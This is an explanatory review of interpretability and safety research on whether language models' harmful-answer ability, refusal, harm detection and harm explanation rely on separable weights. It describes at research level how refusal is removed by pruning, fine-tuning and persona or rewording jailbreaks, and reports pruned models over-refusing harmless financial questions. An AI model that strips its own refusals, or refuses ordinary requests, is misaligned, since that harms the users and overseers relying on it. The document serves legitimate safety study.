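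The harder test doesn't show a further improvement between the two largest models. On AdvBench, harmfulness fell slightly more in the smaller of the two, and on HEx-PHI the smaller model's score after pruning was much lower (0.13 against 0.46). The team warns against reading too much into such differences, because they chose the amount of pruning separately for each model and wanted to show that separation was possible, not to reduce harmfulness as much as possible.

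All four models also belong to one family, and the largest is small compared with current frontier models. The trend is therefore suggestive, but it may not hold in much larger models. Pruning a narrow, harmless skill at each size would help show whether the trend is specific to harmful answers, because larger models may organise many abilities more separately.

Orgad and colleagues think greater separability would make harmful abilities easier to target without damaging general ability. The risk they see is that different harmful abilities may also share more of their weights in larger models, so a change aimed at one might affect the others.

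### What happens to harmless requests?

Pruning made Llama refuse most harmless questions about financial advice, but the Qwen models reacted differently:

| Model | Refusals: before | After | Apologies: before | After | Long answers: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 98.7% | 93.3% |
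| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 45.9% | 98.8% | 89.7% |

The pruned Llama model became nearly useless for this purpose. The Qwen models usually apologised and then answered the question anyway, which is much less damaging. Coherence also declined slightly.

They interpret these results as evidence that the weights behind harmful answers also affect nearby harmless content. But Llama may either have lost the ability to give good financial advice or still have it and refuse to answer. Refusal is a plausible explanation because the Qwen models kept answering at length after an apology. Disabling refusal in the pruned Llama model and then grading its answers to the same harmless questions would distinguish the two explanations.

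The difference between a refusal and a lost ability matters little to a user, since both leave the question unanswered. It would matter more to a developer, because further training on harmless questions might reduce unnecessary refusals, but damaged financial reasoning could be harder to repair. Finance is only one subject, so the size of the problem in medicine, chemistry or computer security remains unclear.

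### A few weights spread over many layers

A small set of weights can be spread across many layers. For refusal, pruning within five to seven consecutive layers was enough to reproduce the full effect. When Orgad and colleagues ran the same search for harmful answers, the shortest block of consecutive layers that worked in Llama covered 16 of its 32 layers. Pruning eight-layer blocks within those 16 never lowered the harmfulness score below 0.61, close to the unpruned score of 0.67.

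In the two Qwen models, pruning weights in even half of the layers reduced harmfulness less than pruning weights in every layer. In the 48-layer model, pruning weights in the best run of 24 layers lowered the harmfulness score to 0.36, compared with 0.13 when the team pruned weights in all 48. The team concludes that the weights behind harmful answers are spread across much more of the model than those behind refusal. Pruning therefore removes a few weights from each of many layers rather than a single harmful step.

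The latest version of the paper therefore makes a narrower claim than the earlier ones. Two earlier versions, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism* and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, describe a compact set of weights that is general across types of harm and distinct from harmless abilities. The latest title drops "unified", and the abstract says that different types of harm share components and that key components of the ability to produce harmful answers are separable from general ability. This narrower claim fits the layer search and the harmful ability that remained in the harder test.

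*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) comes closest to an independent replication. Its method scores weights without gradients, so it does not rely on the SNIP approximation. Pruning again substantially reduced unsafe answers and made models more resistant to attacks, with minimal loss of utility. The paper relates this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains smaller networks that can perform well on their own. Since two scoring methods agree, the basic result is less likely to be an artefact of one formula. But the Mistral results show that unsafe answers can fall because the model refuses more, as well as because it loses the ability to produce them. The Olmo 3 checkpoints remain the best evidence that safety training contributes to the separation.

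## Do refusing, detecting, explaining and producing harm use the same weights?

A model that has lost much of its ability to write harmful answers might still recognise harmful requests, explain what is wrong with them and refuse them. Orgad and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B by pruning the weights behind one ability at a time and measuring the others. In both models, they could disable refusal without removing the harmful answers, and they could also remove most of the harmful answers without disabling refusal. Explaining and detecting harm were harder to separate from the other abilities, and the pattern of overlap differed between the two models.

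### Double dissociations in patients

The double dissociation, in which each of two abilities can fail while the other survives, comes from the study of brain injuries. Medler and colleagues (2005) give the classic example. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients with damage to one area of the left frontal lobe who understood speech fairly well but could not speak. Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back, in the temporal lobe, who could speak but understood little. Together, these cases suggest that speaking and understanding depend on different parts of the brain.

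In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes a similar pair of reading problems. One patient could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words. Another could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers concluded that the brain has one system for looking up whole words and another for applying spelling rules. Bullinaria traces this kind of inference to a 1955 paper by the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber.

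Some double dissociations are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they seem. Suppose patient A scores 90% on speaking and 70% on understanding, while patient B scores 30% and 50%. A is better at speaking than understanding and B is the reverse, but A scores higher than B on both tasks. Both tasks could depend on a single resource, if B has lost more of it and speaking declines faster than understanding as it is lost. This explanation fails if A scores higher than B on one task and lower on the other.

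### How the experiment worked

Orgad and colleagues tested each ability with the same harmful request. They used the request alone to test refusing and producing harmful answers. Before the request, they added a yes-or-no question to test detecting harm, or an instruction to analyse the harm to test explaining it.

Refusals interfered with these tests. After the team pruned the weights behind harmful answers, Llama refused every request for an explanation, up from 50%, and Qwen refused 99%, up from 1%. Qwen also refused to answer 91% of the yes-or-no questions. Because a refusal does not show whether a model could have explained or detected the harm, the team supplied the opening words of the answer, as in the milder test of harmful answers. For detection, they used a phrase that suggested neither "yes" nor "no".

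In the table, † marks results for answers that the team started this way. The two lists of refusal weights are the longer and shorter lists described earlier.

| Model | Ability targeted by pruning | Harmful answers (0–1) | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmful | Explanation (1–5) | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.55† | 85% | 99%† | 2%† | 4.6† | 68% |
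| | Producing harmful answers | 0.04† | 99% | 100%† | 32%† | 4.2† | 64% |
| | Refusing, longer list | 0.78 | 11% | 99% | 63% | 3.8 | 63% |
| | Refusing, shorter list | 0.73 | 6% | 99% | 39% | 3.0 | 67% |
| | Explaining | 0.03 | 23% | 17% | 12% | 1.2 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 0.17† | 100% | 99%† | 0%† | 5.0† | 69% |
| | Producing harmful answers | 0.00† | 100% | 90%† | 8%† | 3.9† | 65% |
| | Refusing, longer list | 0.64 | 19% | 18% | 12% | 2.4 | 64% |
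| | Refusing, shorter list | 0.78 | 4% | 63% | 0% | 3.7 | 69% |
| | Explaining | 0.51† | 98% | 99% | 0% | 3.7 | 70% |
| | Detecting | 0.07† | 81% | 0% | 0% | 4.5† | 66% |

The sets of weights overlap little, and every pairwise Jaccard index is below 0.033. Even that much overlap can be far above chance for sets this small. The behavioural results show more clearly which abilities depend on each other.

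### Refusing and producing harmful answers

Pruning the weights behind harmful answers left Llama refusing 99% of harmful requests and giving almost no usable harmful answers. Pruning the shorter list of refusal weights left it refusing only 6%, and its harmful answers scored 0.73 on average. Qwen showed the same pattern. Each pruned model was far better than the other at the ability it had kept, so more damage to a shared resource in one model than in the other cannot explain the result.

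A more serious problem is that a model can't both refuse and answer the same request. A single internal switch could produce these figures if one intervention pushed it towards refusing and the other towards answering. The model would then still be able to answer, but would refuse to.

The team also took the list of weights for harmful answers and the shorter list for refusal from opposite ends of one ranking, which runs from the weights that most support harmful answers to those that most suppress them. No weight could be on both lists, so their lack of overlap is not evidence that harmful answers and refusal have separate mechanisms.

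The harder test from the previous section provides better evidence. Pruning made answers to harmful requests much less harmful even when the team had also disabled refusal, and the models often responded with incoherent text. If pruning had only made the models more likely to refuse, disabling refusal should have restored the usable answers.

### Explaining why a request is harmful

Orgad and colleagues conclude that models can lose the ability to produce harmful content and still explain why it is harmful. The Llama results support this fairly well, since pruning the weights selected for harmful answers lowered its explanation score only from 4.6 to 4.2. In Qwen, the same pruning lowered the score from 5.0 to 3.9, nearly as low as the 3.7 it reached when the team pruned the weights selected for explaining. However, Qwen's explanations were more coherent after pruning for harmful answers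 (0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1) than after pruning for explaining (0.71).

Removing refusal damaged both models' ability to explain why a request was harmful. With the longer list pruned, Qwen scored only 2.4 on explanation. Its reasons were fluent but often absurd. Asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, it wrote that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. Its reason against helping with a cyberattack was that the attack would be expensive and slow, and it wrote that someone who wanted to hack a government database had probably meant to write "check". The same model could still produce harmful answers, with an average score of 0.64.

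Pruning the shorter list caused a different problem, because the models then tended to answer the harmful request instead of explaining what was wrong with it. Their scores, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen, may therefore partly reflect the models not attempting an explanation rather than being unable to give one. The comparison with the unpruned models is also slightly unfair, because the team supplied the opening words of only the unpruned models' explanations, and a good opening could raise the score.

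When the team pruned weights in Llama to target its ability to explain harm, they disrupted almost everything the model did with harmful requests. The coherence of its explanations fell from 0.82 to 0.24 and that of its harmful answers from 0.72 to 0.23. It refused only 23% of harmful requests and called only 17% of them harmful. It still answered trivia questions about as accurately and coherently as before. The pruned weights seem to matter for writing about harm in general, so this experiment cannot show whether Llama has a separate ability to explain it.

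The same intervention was more selective in Qwen. The model still refused 98% of harmful requests and called 99% of them harmful, although it gave neither a "yes" nor a "no" for 38% of the harmless ones. The intervention also raised the harmfulness score of its answers from 0.17 to 0.51 when the team supplied the opening words. Orgad and colleagues suggest that some of the weights for explaining also contribute to refusal. This would fit with their finding that pruning the refusal weights damaged explanation.

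### Detecting harm

In Llama, the team could not find weights whose removal disabled detection without damaging other abilities. As they pruned more weights, detection, trivia accuracy and coherence declined and eventually collapsed together. They conclude that detection in Llama is closely tied to basic language ability.

That conclusion is too broad, because pruning weights chosen for other abilities made Llama's detection much less accurate with only modest general damage. With the longer list of refusal weights pruned, Llama still called 99% of harmful requests harmful, but it also called 63% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. Its combined detection score fell from about 0.99 to 0.68, while its trivia accuracy fell by five points. Pruning can therefore remove much of Llama's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones without much general damage, though its tendency to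 recognise harmful requests may be hard to remove that way.

The same distinction matters for the claim that models still understand harm after losing the ability to produce it. After the weights behind harmful answers were pruned, Llama labelled every harmful request as harmful, but also 32% of the harmless ones. Pruning may have made it worse at telling the two apart, or just more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether a request is harmful. Comparing the probability of "yes" for each request would show which. If harmful requests still ranked above harmless ones, pruning would have made "yes" more likely without making the model worse at telling them apart. Either way, using its answers to filter requests would block many harmless ones.

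Removing refusal made Llama call too many harmless requests harmful, but made Qwen miss harmful ones. Qwen recognised only 18% of harmful requests with the longer list pruned and 63% with the shorter list. Refusal and detection evidently depend on some of the same weights or processes in both models, but damaging these weights does not simply make a model more permissive.

Orgad and colleagues report that they could isolate detection in Qwen. When asked whether a request was harmful, the pruned model answered "no" for practically every request, harmful or not. It still refused 81% of harmful requests, so it must have distinguished many of them from ordinary ones. Perhaps it had lost the ability to answer "yes" to the question rather than the ability to recognise harm. Its explanations were still good, at 4.5, but they do not settle this because the prompt for explanations already states that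 the request is harmful.

The intervention also damaged general ability, lowering average accuracy on the six multiple-choice tasks from 66% to 51%. One of the six, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a reluctance to say "yes" may explain some of the loss, but not all of it. BoolQ accuracy would have to fall by 90 points to lower the six-task average by 15, and a model that always said "no" would still get many BoolQ questions right. Detection is therefore not cleanly separable from general ability in Qwen either, even though trivia accuracy fell by only three points.

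### Harmfulness and refusal in the activations

Researchers can also use activations to test whether a model's judgement of harm is separate from its refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, which includes the markers that close the user's turn. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the input they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. When the model refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the request, and those for harmful requests that it refused at the end of the input.

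Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier point and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, so the effect on refusals alone could not show that the directions do different things.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, working with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, tested whether the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction have different effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". They infer that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm.

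The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, but the inference about judgement is weaker. A reader of the team's post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by prompting words that express refusal in that context. If so, it might push the model towards "No" whether or not the model judges the request harmful. This fits the team's own example, in which adding the refusal direction changes the answer to a request about making a bomb from "Certainly" to "No", though the request is no less harmful.

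Other results suggest that the harmfulness signal often remains when refusal fails. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed it. Among harmful requests that succeeded in getting Qwen2 to answer through persuasion, a classifier based on the model's own harmfulness signal flagged 75% as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, flagged 17.8%.

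Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the signals for harm and refusal are distinct but linked. They searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for features that influence refusal in seven categories of harm, such as violence. They classed features that appeared in every category as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Reversing the harm features weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Reversing random sets of features a hundred times larger weakened them by only 5% and 19%.

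This supports a sequence in which the model first detects harm and then moves towards refusal. The labels are less certain, because a general feature for "this is harmful" would also appear in every category and so be counted as a refusal feature. Yeo and colleagues also started their search from features that resembled the refusal direction, so it would miss representations of harm unrelated to refusal. This makes a link between the two sets easier to find.

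Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. The team found the same general structure in five model families. The five layers where Orgad and colleagues could disable refusal run from about a third to halfway through the same model, close to where the directions are most similar. This may help explain why pruning refusal weights also disrupted detection and explanation, though nobody has tested the connection directly.

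Chua and colleagues also measured both signals at layer 27 during attacks that got past refusal. When the attack asked the model to play a persona, the refusal signal fell but the harmfulness signal stayed high. When the attack reworded the request, the harmfulness signal fell and the refusal signal stayed high, so a strong refusal signal at that layer is evidently not enough to make the model refuse.

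In both cases, the harmfulness signal was strong once the model started writing its answer. The team concludes that models recognise harmful content while producing it. However, they defined this signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may partly reflect the topic of the text rather than a judgement that the text is harmful.

None of these studies shows that harmfulness and refusal use separate weights. A direction usually combines nearly all the numbers in an activation vector, so the same weight can contribute to two directions at right angles. The activation studies show that a model can register harm without refusing. This is compatible with the pruning experiments, which show that disabling refusal can also damage the model's judgement of harm.

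### Can a single system produce a double dissociation?

A double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a small neural network that pronounced words by way of their meaning and used the same components for abstract and concrete words. Damage to the connections from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to a group of units that cleaned up the network's representation of meaning mainly impaired concrete words. According to Bullinaria, abstract words had sparser meanings in this model and relied less on the clean-up units.

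Bullinaria argues that the disagreement is largely about the word "module". The two places Plaut damaged contribute differently to the two kinds of word, but they are not modules in the usual sense. Bullinaria also found that very small networks can produce misleading double dissociations because a single unit may have a large effect. These dissociations usually disappeared in larger networks, leaving only one kind of item more fragile than the other. But general damage can produce a double dissociation even in a large network if the two kinds of item differ in both frequency and regularity.

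Language models are far larger than these networks, but the problem could still arise. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work on "super weights", single weights whose removal can wreck a model. General damage is a less likely explanation, though, because pruning random weights of similar size in the same matrices had almost no effect. Plaut also warned that equal amounts of damage to the same network can have quite different effects, so single cases may mislead. The pruning results are averages over three runs, which reduces this risk.

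Plaut's main objection still applies to any claim that refusing and producing harmful answers are separate modules. The team searched billions of weights for small sets with selective effects, and two abilities that share most of their weights could still differ in a few critical ones. The researchers say the weights they found are not a complete mechanism, although they also describe the results as evidence of a "modular organization".

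The objection is weaker against the claim that the abilities are separable. Selective damage is enough to show that refusal can fail while harmful answers remain, even if the two abilities are not separate modules. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater similarly argues that double dissociations cannot by themselves reveal modules, but that even a single dissociation can rule out theories that cannot reproduce it. The pruning results rule out the theory that harmful answers and refusals depend on the same weights to the same degree.

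### Which abilities separate?

Refusing and producing harmful answers are the only pair that separates in both directions in both models. For most other pairs, one ability largely survives damage aimed at the other, but not the reverse, or the experiment tested only one direction:

| Pair | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing and producing harmful answers | Separate in both directions | Separate in both directions |
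| Producing harmful answers and explaining harm | Explaining mostly survives the loss of harmful answers, but not the reverse | Harmful answers survive damage to explaining, but not the reverse |
| Refusing and explaining harm | Damage to either impairs the other | Refusing survives damage to explaining, but not the reverse |
| Refusing and detecting harm | Removing refusal causes many false alarms; reverse not tested | Refusing mostly survives the loss of "yes" answers, but detection suffers when refusal goes |
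| Producing harmful answers and detecting harm | Removing harmful answers causes false alarms; reverse not tested | Detection mostly survives; harmful answers fell from an already low level in the reverse test |
| Explaining and detecting harm | Detection fails with explaining; reverse not tested | Each mostly survives damage to the other |

The entries for explaining and detecting in Qwen are the least certain. Pruning impaired its explanations only moderately, and may have stopped the model from answering in the detection test's format rather than from recognizing harm. Repeating that test in other formats, such as sorting requests into two groups without using "yes" or "no", would help show which it was.

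## If refusal shares weights with general ability, is it harder to remove?

Refusal needs many weights that general ability also needs, although zeroing a small exclusive set is enough to stop most refusals. Suppose a developer could train a model without that exclusive set, so that refusal used only shared weights. It might then seem that nobody could remove refusal without making the model less capable. The argument goes like this:

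1. Refusal depends on certain weights.
2. General ability depends on the same weights.
3. Removing refusal means disabling those weights.
4. So removing refusal damages general ability.

Sharing weights with general ability does not necessarily make refusal harder to remove. It would if general ability depended on those weights as heavily as refusal does and disabling them were the only way to stop refusals, but neither is generally true.

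### Partial dependence and small adjustments

General ability can depend on a weight to varying degrees. For example, when Orgad and colleagues pruned their longer list of refusal weights from Llama 3.1 8B, the model lost only five points of trivia accuracy, so its general ability mostly didn't depend on those weights.

Pruning also tests only one change to each weight, which is setting it to zero. Suppose two weights have the values 0.5 and 0.3. Arithmetic works only if their sum stays near 0.8, and refusal works only if their difference stays near 0.2. Setting either weight to zero breaks both behaviours, so a pruning test would show that both depend on the same two weights. But changing both weights to 0.4 keeps the sum at 0.8 and reduces the difference to zero, so arithmetic still works and refusal fails.

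The security of refusal therefore depends on the least damaging change that removes it. If θ stands for the model's weights, Δ for a change to them and U for general ability, the protection that refusal gets from general ability is

C = min [U(θ) − U(θ + Δ)],

where the minimum covers every change within an attacker's means that stops the model refusing. An experiment that removes refusal and measures the damage gives only an upper limit on C, because some other change might do less damage.

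### Shared neurons with different activations

One weight can also serve two behaviours on different inputs. Its contribution is its value multiplied by the activation that reaches it. If something earlier in the network changes that activation only for harmful requests, refusal can fail while the weight and its contribution to arithmetic stay the same.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied neurons that harmlessness and helpfulness share. They trained two copies of each of three models, one to prefer harmless answers and the other helpful ones. This training only rescaled the activations of neurons in the MLP blocks, so both copies kept the same original weights. About 15,000 of the neurons whose activations changed most were the same in both copies. While one copy wrote its answers, the team replaced the activations of these shared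 neurons with the other copy's. The table shows how this changed two automated scores, where a higher harm score means less safe answers.

| Model | Helpful activations in the harmless copy: harm | Helpfulness | Harmless activations in the helpful copy: harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

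Training for harmlessness had lowered Llama 2's harm score by 9.4 points, so the helpful copy's activations undid roughly all of that reduction. The same neurons, with the same weights, can evidently support either behaviour. Chen and colleagues think this explains why safety training tends to make models less helpful.

But helpfulness in this experiment is not the same as general ability. The neurons for reasoning overlapped much less with those for harmlessness than the neurons for helpfulness did. The team also measured helpfulness on a benchmark designed to provoke unsafe answers, where a refusal may count as unhelpful, so part of the trade-off could come from the test. The experiment also compares two copies of a model rather than one model on two kinds of input.

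### Does freezing the refusal weights protect them?

If which weights produce refusal determined how robust it is, freezing those weights during further training should preserve it. Wei and colleagues tested this on the Llama 2 7B chat model. They froze the weights that ranked highest for safety and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model then answered.

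| Share of weights frozen | After 10 harmless examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights more than halved the damage from 10 examples but made almost no difference with 100. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) still cites this result as evidence that freezing does not generally prevent later attacks.

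Li and Kim report more protection. They froze whole units instead of single weights, and included some of the mixed units that they could not assign to either safety or utility. In one version they froze all the safety units plus mixed units amounting to 6% of the model, and in another all the safety and mixed units. These are the shares of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, according to an automated judge:

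| Model | Training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety units and some mixed units frozen | Safety units and all mixed units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | Alpaca | 2.4% | 18.4% | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| | Dolly | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 5.8% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| | Dolly | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 45.5% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
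| | GSM8K | 45.5% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 80.3% |

Freezing the smaller set prevented about 40% of the increase in unsafe answers in Llama 2, but only 12–15% in Llama 3 and 9–29% in Mistral. Li and Kim attribute the weak result for Mistral to its weak safety training, which left little to preserve.

They contrast their method with that of Wei and colleagues, which failed after 50 examples, while theirs still worked after training on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. But the training did much less damage in their study. With nothing frozen, Llama 2 answered only 5.3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench after training, compared with 94% after 100 examples in the earlier study. Both figures count any response without a stock refusal as an answer. The 10-example runs of Wei and colleagues are a closer comparison, and freezing helped in those too. Both studies therefore suggest that freezing limits mild damage,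 and the earlier one shows that it fails against more severe damage.

The amount frozen doesn't explain the difference, since all the frozen safety and mixed units make up about 72% of Llama 2's units, close to the 67% of weights frozen in the earlier study. Li and Kim think the difference comes from freezing whole neurons. This is plausible, because training can still change what a neuron does if only some of its weights are frozen. But their choice of neurons may matter less than they suggest. When they froze a similar number of neurons chosen by the method of Zhao and colleagues, 12.4% of answers were unsafe after Alpaca training, compared with 12.1% for their own choice. Freezing an equal number of random units would show how much of the protection depends on which units are frozen.

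*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) warns that freezing could also make it harder for a model to learn new tasks. Li and Kim found no such effect on ten benchmarks, although they gave the partly frozen models twice as many passes through the training data. Most of those benchmarks test what a model already knew, so they are weak evidence of how well it can learn something difficult.

Whoever runs the training decides whether to freeze any weights. Freezing can help a well-meaning user avoid weakening refusal by accident, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded an open-weight model from training all of it.

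### A route around the original weights

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original refusal mechanism. Their experiment can't establish this, because a third of the weights remained free to change and some of those probably contributed to refusal. Li and Kim's comparison is stronger evidence, because it shows that refusal can fail with all its original weights in place. They trained Llama 2 on Dolly by adding learned vectors to each layer and leaving every original weight unchanged. The share of answers with the highest harmfulness rating rose from 0.3% to 26.5%, more than the 18.8% reached when training could change the whole model.

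In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model before and after such a failure. They gave the model extra refusal training, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, after which it answered 60% of harmful requests. At each layer, they converted the activations into scores for possible next words, as if that layer were the last. The scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, as they had before the fine-tuning. But the scores for words that begin a compliant answer now rose earlier and ended up higher. The fine-tuning seems to have overridden the refusal signal instead of erasing it.

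They also replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with those of the refusing model. Doing this after the last layer restored 97% of the lead that refusal words had over compliant ones. This result is nearly guaranteed, since those activations almost completely determine the next word. The same replacement in earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the change happens late in the network.

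Refusal was also easy to restore. After training on ten example refusals, the model again answered no harmful requests. Even without further training, starting each answer with an apology reduced the share of harmful requests it answered from 60% to 2%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests and has only lost the connection between recognising them and refusing. The apology result is weaker evidence for this, because a refusal is a natural way to continue an apology.

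Their other main evidence is that fine-tuning made refusals more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one MLP matrix in the last layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. They take this to mean that fine-tuning makes the route to refusal fragile. But they measure sensitivity using the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, and this gradient tends to be larger when refusals are unlikely. Some of the increase could therefore come from the model refusing less.

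A trainer might instead try to avoid the sensitive weights by choosing updates that initially don't affect safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this gives false reassurance. Near the trained weights, the damage to safety from a small change Δ is approximately

½ Δᵀ F Δ,

where the matrix F records how sensitive the model's safe answers are to changes in each direction. Springer and colleagues assume that a few directions account for most of this sensitivity, and that training starts out at right angles to them. Training follows a curved path, however, because the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. If the path bends towards the sensitive directions with strength γ, the distance moved along them after time t grows at least in proportion to γt². The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it is at least proportional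 to

λγ²t⁴,

where λ is the sensitivity of safety along those directions. At this rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

The proof applies only to early training and assumes that the path bends this way, so it shows how avoiding a location can fail, but not that it always will. Guo and colleagues found some results that fit the theory. They selected 100 harmless examples whose initial effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful training. After training on these, Llama 3.1 8B still answered 53% or 67% of harmful requests, depending on the selection method, compared with 76% after training on random examples. The theory does not explain why freezing fails, though, because frozen weights cannot drift. The unfrozen weights must disrupt refusal in some other way.

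### What does losing refusal cost?

Guo and colleagues also measured general ability in two chat models before and after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca examples:

| Model | Training examples | Harmful requests answered | MMLU | BoolQ | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| | 100 | 75.4% | 55.0% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| | 5,000 | 71.2% | 28.0% | 72.6% | 55.4% |
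| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 7.3% | 74.3% | 85.9% | 81.7% |
| | 100 | 63.6% | 69.7% | 85.2% | 74.5% |
| | 5,000 | 57.9% | 50.6% | 77.5% | 66.3% |

They describe the loss of general ability as limited, but Llama lost nearly 14 points on MMLU after 100 examples, which is substantial. The training evidently damages general ability in ways unrelated to refusal, so this loss doesn't show that general ability protects refusal. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score had fallen almost to the 25% expected from guessing, yet the model answered slightly fewer harmful requests than it did after 100.

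The same team found a much smaller loss when training changed only small add-on matrices. After 5,000 examples, Llama answered 45% of harmful requests and had lost just over three points on MMLU. Targeted pruning can reduce general ability even less. Pruning the shorter list of Orgad and colleagues lowered trivia accuracy by at most one point, though it also damaged explanations of harm. In Mistral, Li and Kim pruned safety units amounting to 2% of the model, which raised the share of successful attacks from 17% to 91% and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. If removing refusal unavoidably reduces general ability in these models, the loss is therefore probably no more than a few points on standard benchmarks. These are all small models from 2024 or earlier, so the loss could be different in the strongest open-weight models.

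Removing refusal doesn't make a model more capable either. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) compared three sizes of a code model on a security-sensitive programming task. The largest had refused every request, but it completed most of them once refusal was removed. The smallest had rarely refused, and it did no better after the removal. The danger of removing refusal therefore depends on what the model could already do.

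### The advantages of separation

Refusal is easier to remove if it uses different weights from general ability, but it is also easier to inspect, repair and strengthen. A company that keeps its weights private gets mainly the benefits of this separation. If a model's weights are open, anyone who downloads them can use knowledge of which weights control refusal to disable it.

Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of safety neurons just before the model began its answer. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be unsafe with an average accuracy of 79% on four benchmarks not used to train it. *NeuroBreak* (2025) describes a system in which experts examine safety neurons to see how an attack gets past refusal, then retrain only those neurons. Retraining took less than a minute for a model with eight billion weights and about a minute for one with 70 billion.

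*NeST* (2026) describes a similar way to strengthen refusal. It groups the safety neurons into clusters and trains one shared update for each cluster, with every other weight frozen. The training data pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Developers can reuse the list of neurons to strengthen refusal in later fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

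A developer might also avoid the conflict between helpfulness and safety by training new behaviour into redundant parts of the network. Li and Kim trained an early Llama model to follow instructions by changing only the 20% of units they classed as redundant. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 9.2% to 13.4%, whereas training the whole model lowered it to 8.8%. But training the whole model gave a better result on MMLU, 37.8% against 33.7%. They trained it on ordinary instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusal would work as well in those units, or whether an attacker could remove it more easily.

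## Can refusal be deliberately tied to general ability?

Wei and colleagues hoped that developers would find ways to merge the weights critical to safety with those for general ability, so that nobody could isolate the safety weights, but they did not build such a model. They also suggested using the size of the isolated set as a rough measure of how brittle a model's refusals are.

Some later methods make refusal harder to find, or train it to survive a particular kind of edit. Others try to make a model less capable if someone trains it to be harmful. Shared weights alone do not cause this loss of ability, so a developer would have to train the model to make its general ability depend on refusal.

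### Training refusal to survive an edit

Many defences respond to the discovery that erasing a single refusal direction stops most refusals. The simplest makes the refusal longer. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes Extended-Refusal, a 2025 method that spreads a refusal over many tokens so that it depends less on the first few words of the answer.

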